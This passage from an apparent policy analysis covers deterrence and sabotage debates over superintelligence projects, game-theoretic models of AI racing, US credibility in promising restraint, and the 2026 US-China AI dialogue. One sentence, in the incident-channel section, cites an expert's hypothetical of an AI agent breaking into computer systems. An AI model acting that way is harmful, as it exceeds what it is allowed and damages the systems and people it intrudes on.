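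Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would show the others what it intended. They also doubted that any state would persist if it expected such a strong response. The first part of the reply is persuasive, but it describes slowing a project down rather than deterring it. To be deterred, the challenger has to expect to lose more than its project, and the actions most likely to cause that loss are also the most likely to start a war.

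They argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself. States that fear a rival's superintelligence may attack whether or not anyone has written rules for it, and agreed steps would make the attacks more limited and easier to understand. This is a good answer if governments are already that frightened. Abecassis, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that governments would show so much foresight. If the three are right, a declared policy of sabotage could create a conflict that would not otherwise happen.

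The parties to the draft agreement would promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation. A country that had already broken the agreement to build superintelligence might not keep that promise. The attacks that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents were all against Iraq or Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of how China would respond to an American strike, or the United States to a Chinese one.

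### If everyone would share the catastrophe

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a model in which states do not restrain themselves without a threat, even if superintelligence is very dangerous. In the model, two similar players are already racing, the winner takes practically everything, and a catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that deploying first is worth 10 if it goes well, but whichever side deploys first, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 50. Deploying first is then worth 7 − 15, or −8, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −15. The expected loss from the catastrophe, 15, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Each side does better by going first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of conditions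 in which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025 by modelling the choice before the race begins. If the expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, and each side expects the other to hold back, neither wants to start. With the same numbers, a side that holds back gets 0 if its rival also holds back and −15 if its rival deploys. Holding back is better as long as the chance that the rival deploys is below 53%.

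A jointly approved threat could help by lowering that chance. A state that trusts the council to stop its rival has less reason to race, even if it doesn't fear punishment. But if either side can block approval, the state has little assurance that the council will stop its rival. Tan also warns that verification can slow a race during development but then make the last stage, when one side is close enough to break out, unstable. Tan proposes making the deploying side liable for damage and sharing the winnings, so that losing the race is less terrible.

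Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a state has to race because its rival will. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI may be feasible soon and would let its owner dominate others, but still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, because it adds to the risk of catastrophe and encourages the rival to race. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, and think that deterrence becomes unstable if missile attack is the only option left. This is a reason to keep less violent kinds of sabotage possible by not protecting data centres too well.

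### The promise that has to accompany the threat

A rival may attack an American project because it expects the United States to use superintelligence against it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asked how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival. They identified two difficulties. A penalty for breaking the promise that seems large now may look trivial to a country that can dominate the world, and a government that sincerely makes the promise may change its mind or lose office. Audience costs would probably not help much, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the country gained from it.

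The promise does not have to be perfect, though. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that such dominance is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then use its power to destroy China's government, for an overall chance of 12%. If China would start a war to prevent any danger above 10%, reassurance that halved the 40% estimate would lower the danger to 6% and remove the reason for war. China would need less reassurance if its initial estimate of the danger were lower.

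Approval conditions could strengthen a promise not to use powerful AI against other countries, even though they weaken a threat to sabotage. A president who needs Congress's consent for such use is easier to trust than one who can act alone. Patell and Guest include war powers among the institutions that the United States could use to show restraint. Congress could approve attacks on prohibited projects in advance and still require a separate vote for any other use of powerful AI against a foreign state.

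The US government's promises also have to cover what American companies do. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. A company that ignored a limit could therefore provoke a response against the United States.

### What the United States and China have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China called them the AI Dialogue, but both said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted statement commits either country to limit training,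 allow inspections or respond to a violation.

The incident channel had no starting date when the governments announced it. They also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident had to be before one told the other. He thought a likely case would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the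 two countries would allow.

The next round of talks was due in November. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was established but the channel was still being set up. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) does not mention whether the November round had taken place. Once the channel works, it could carry the kind of notice that begins a complaint under the draft agreement, but neither government has promised to answer within 36 hours or let anyone in to check its answer.
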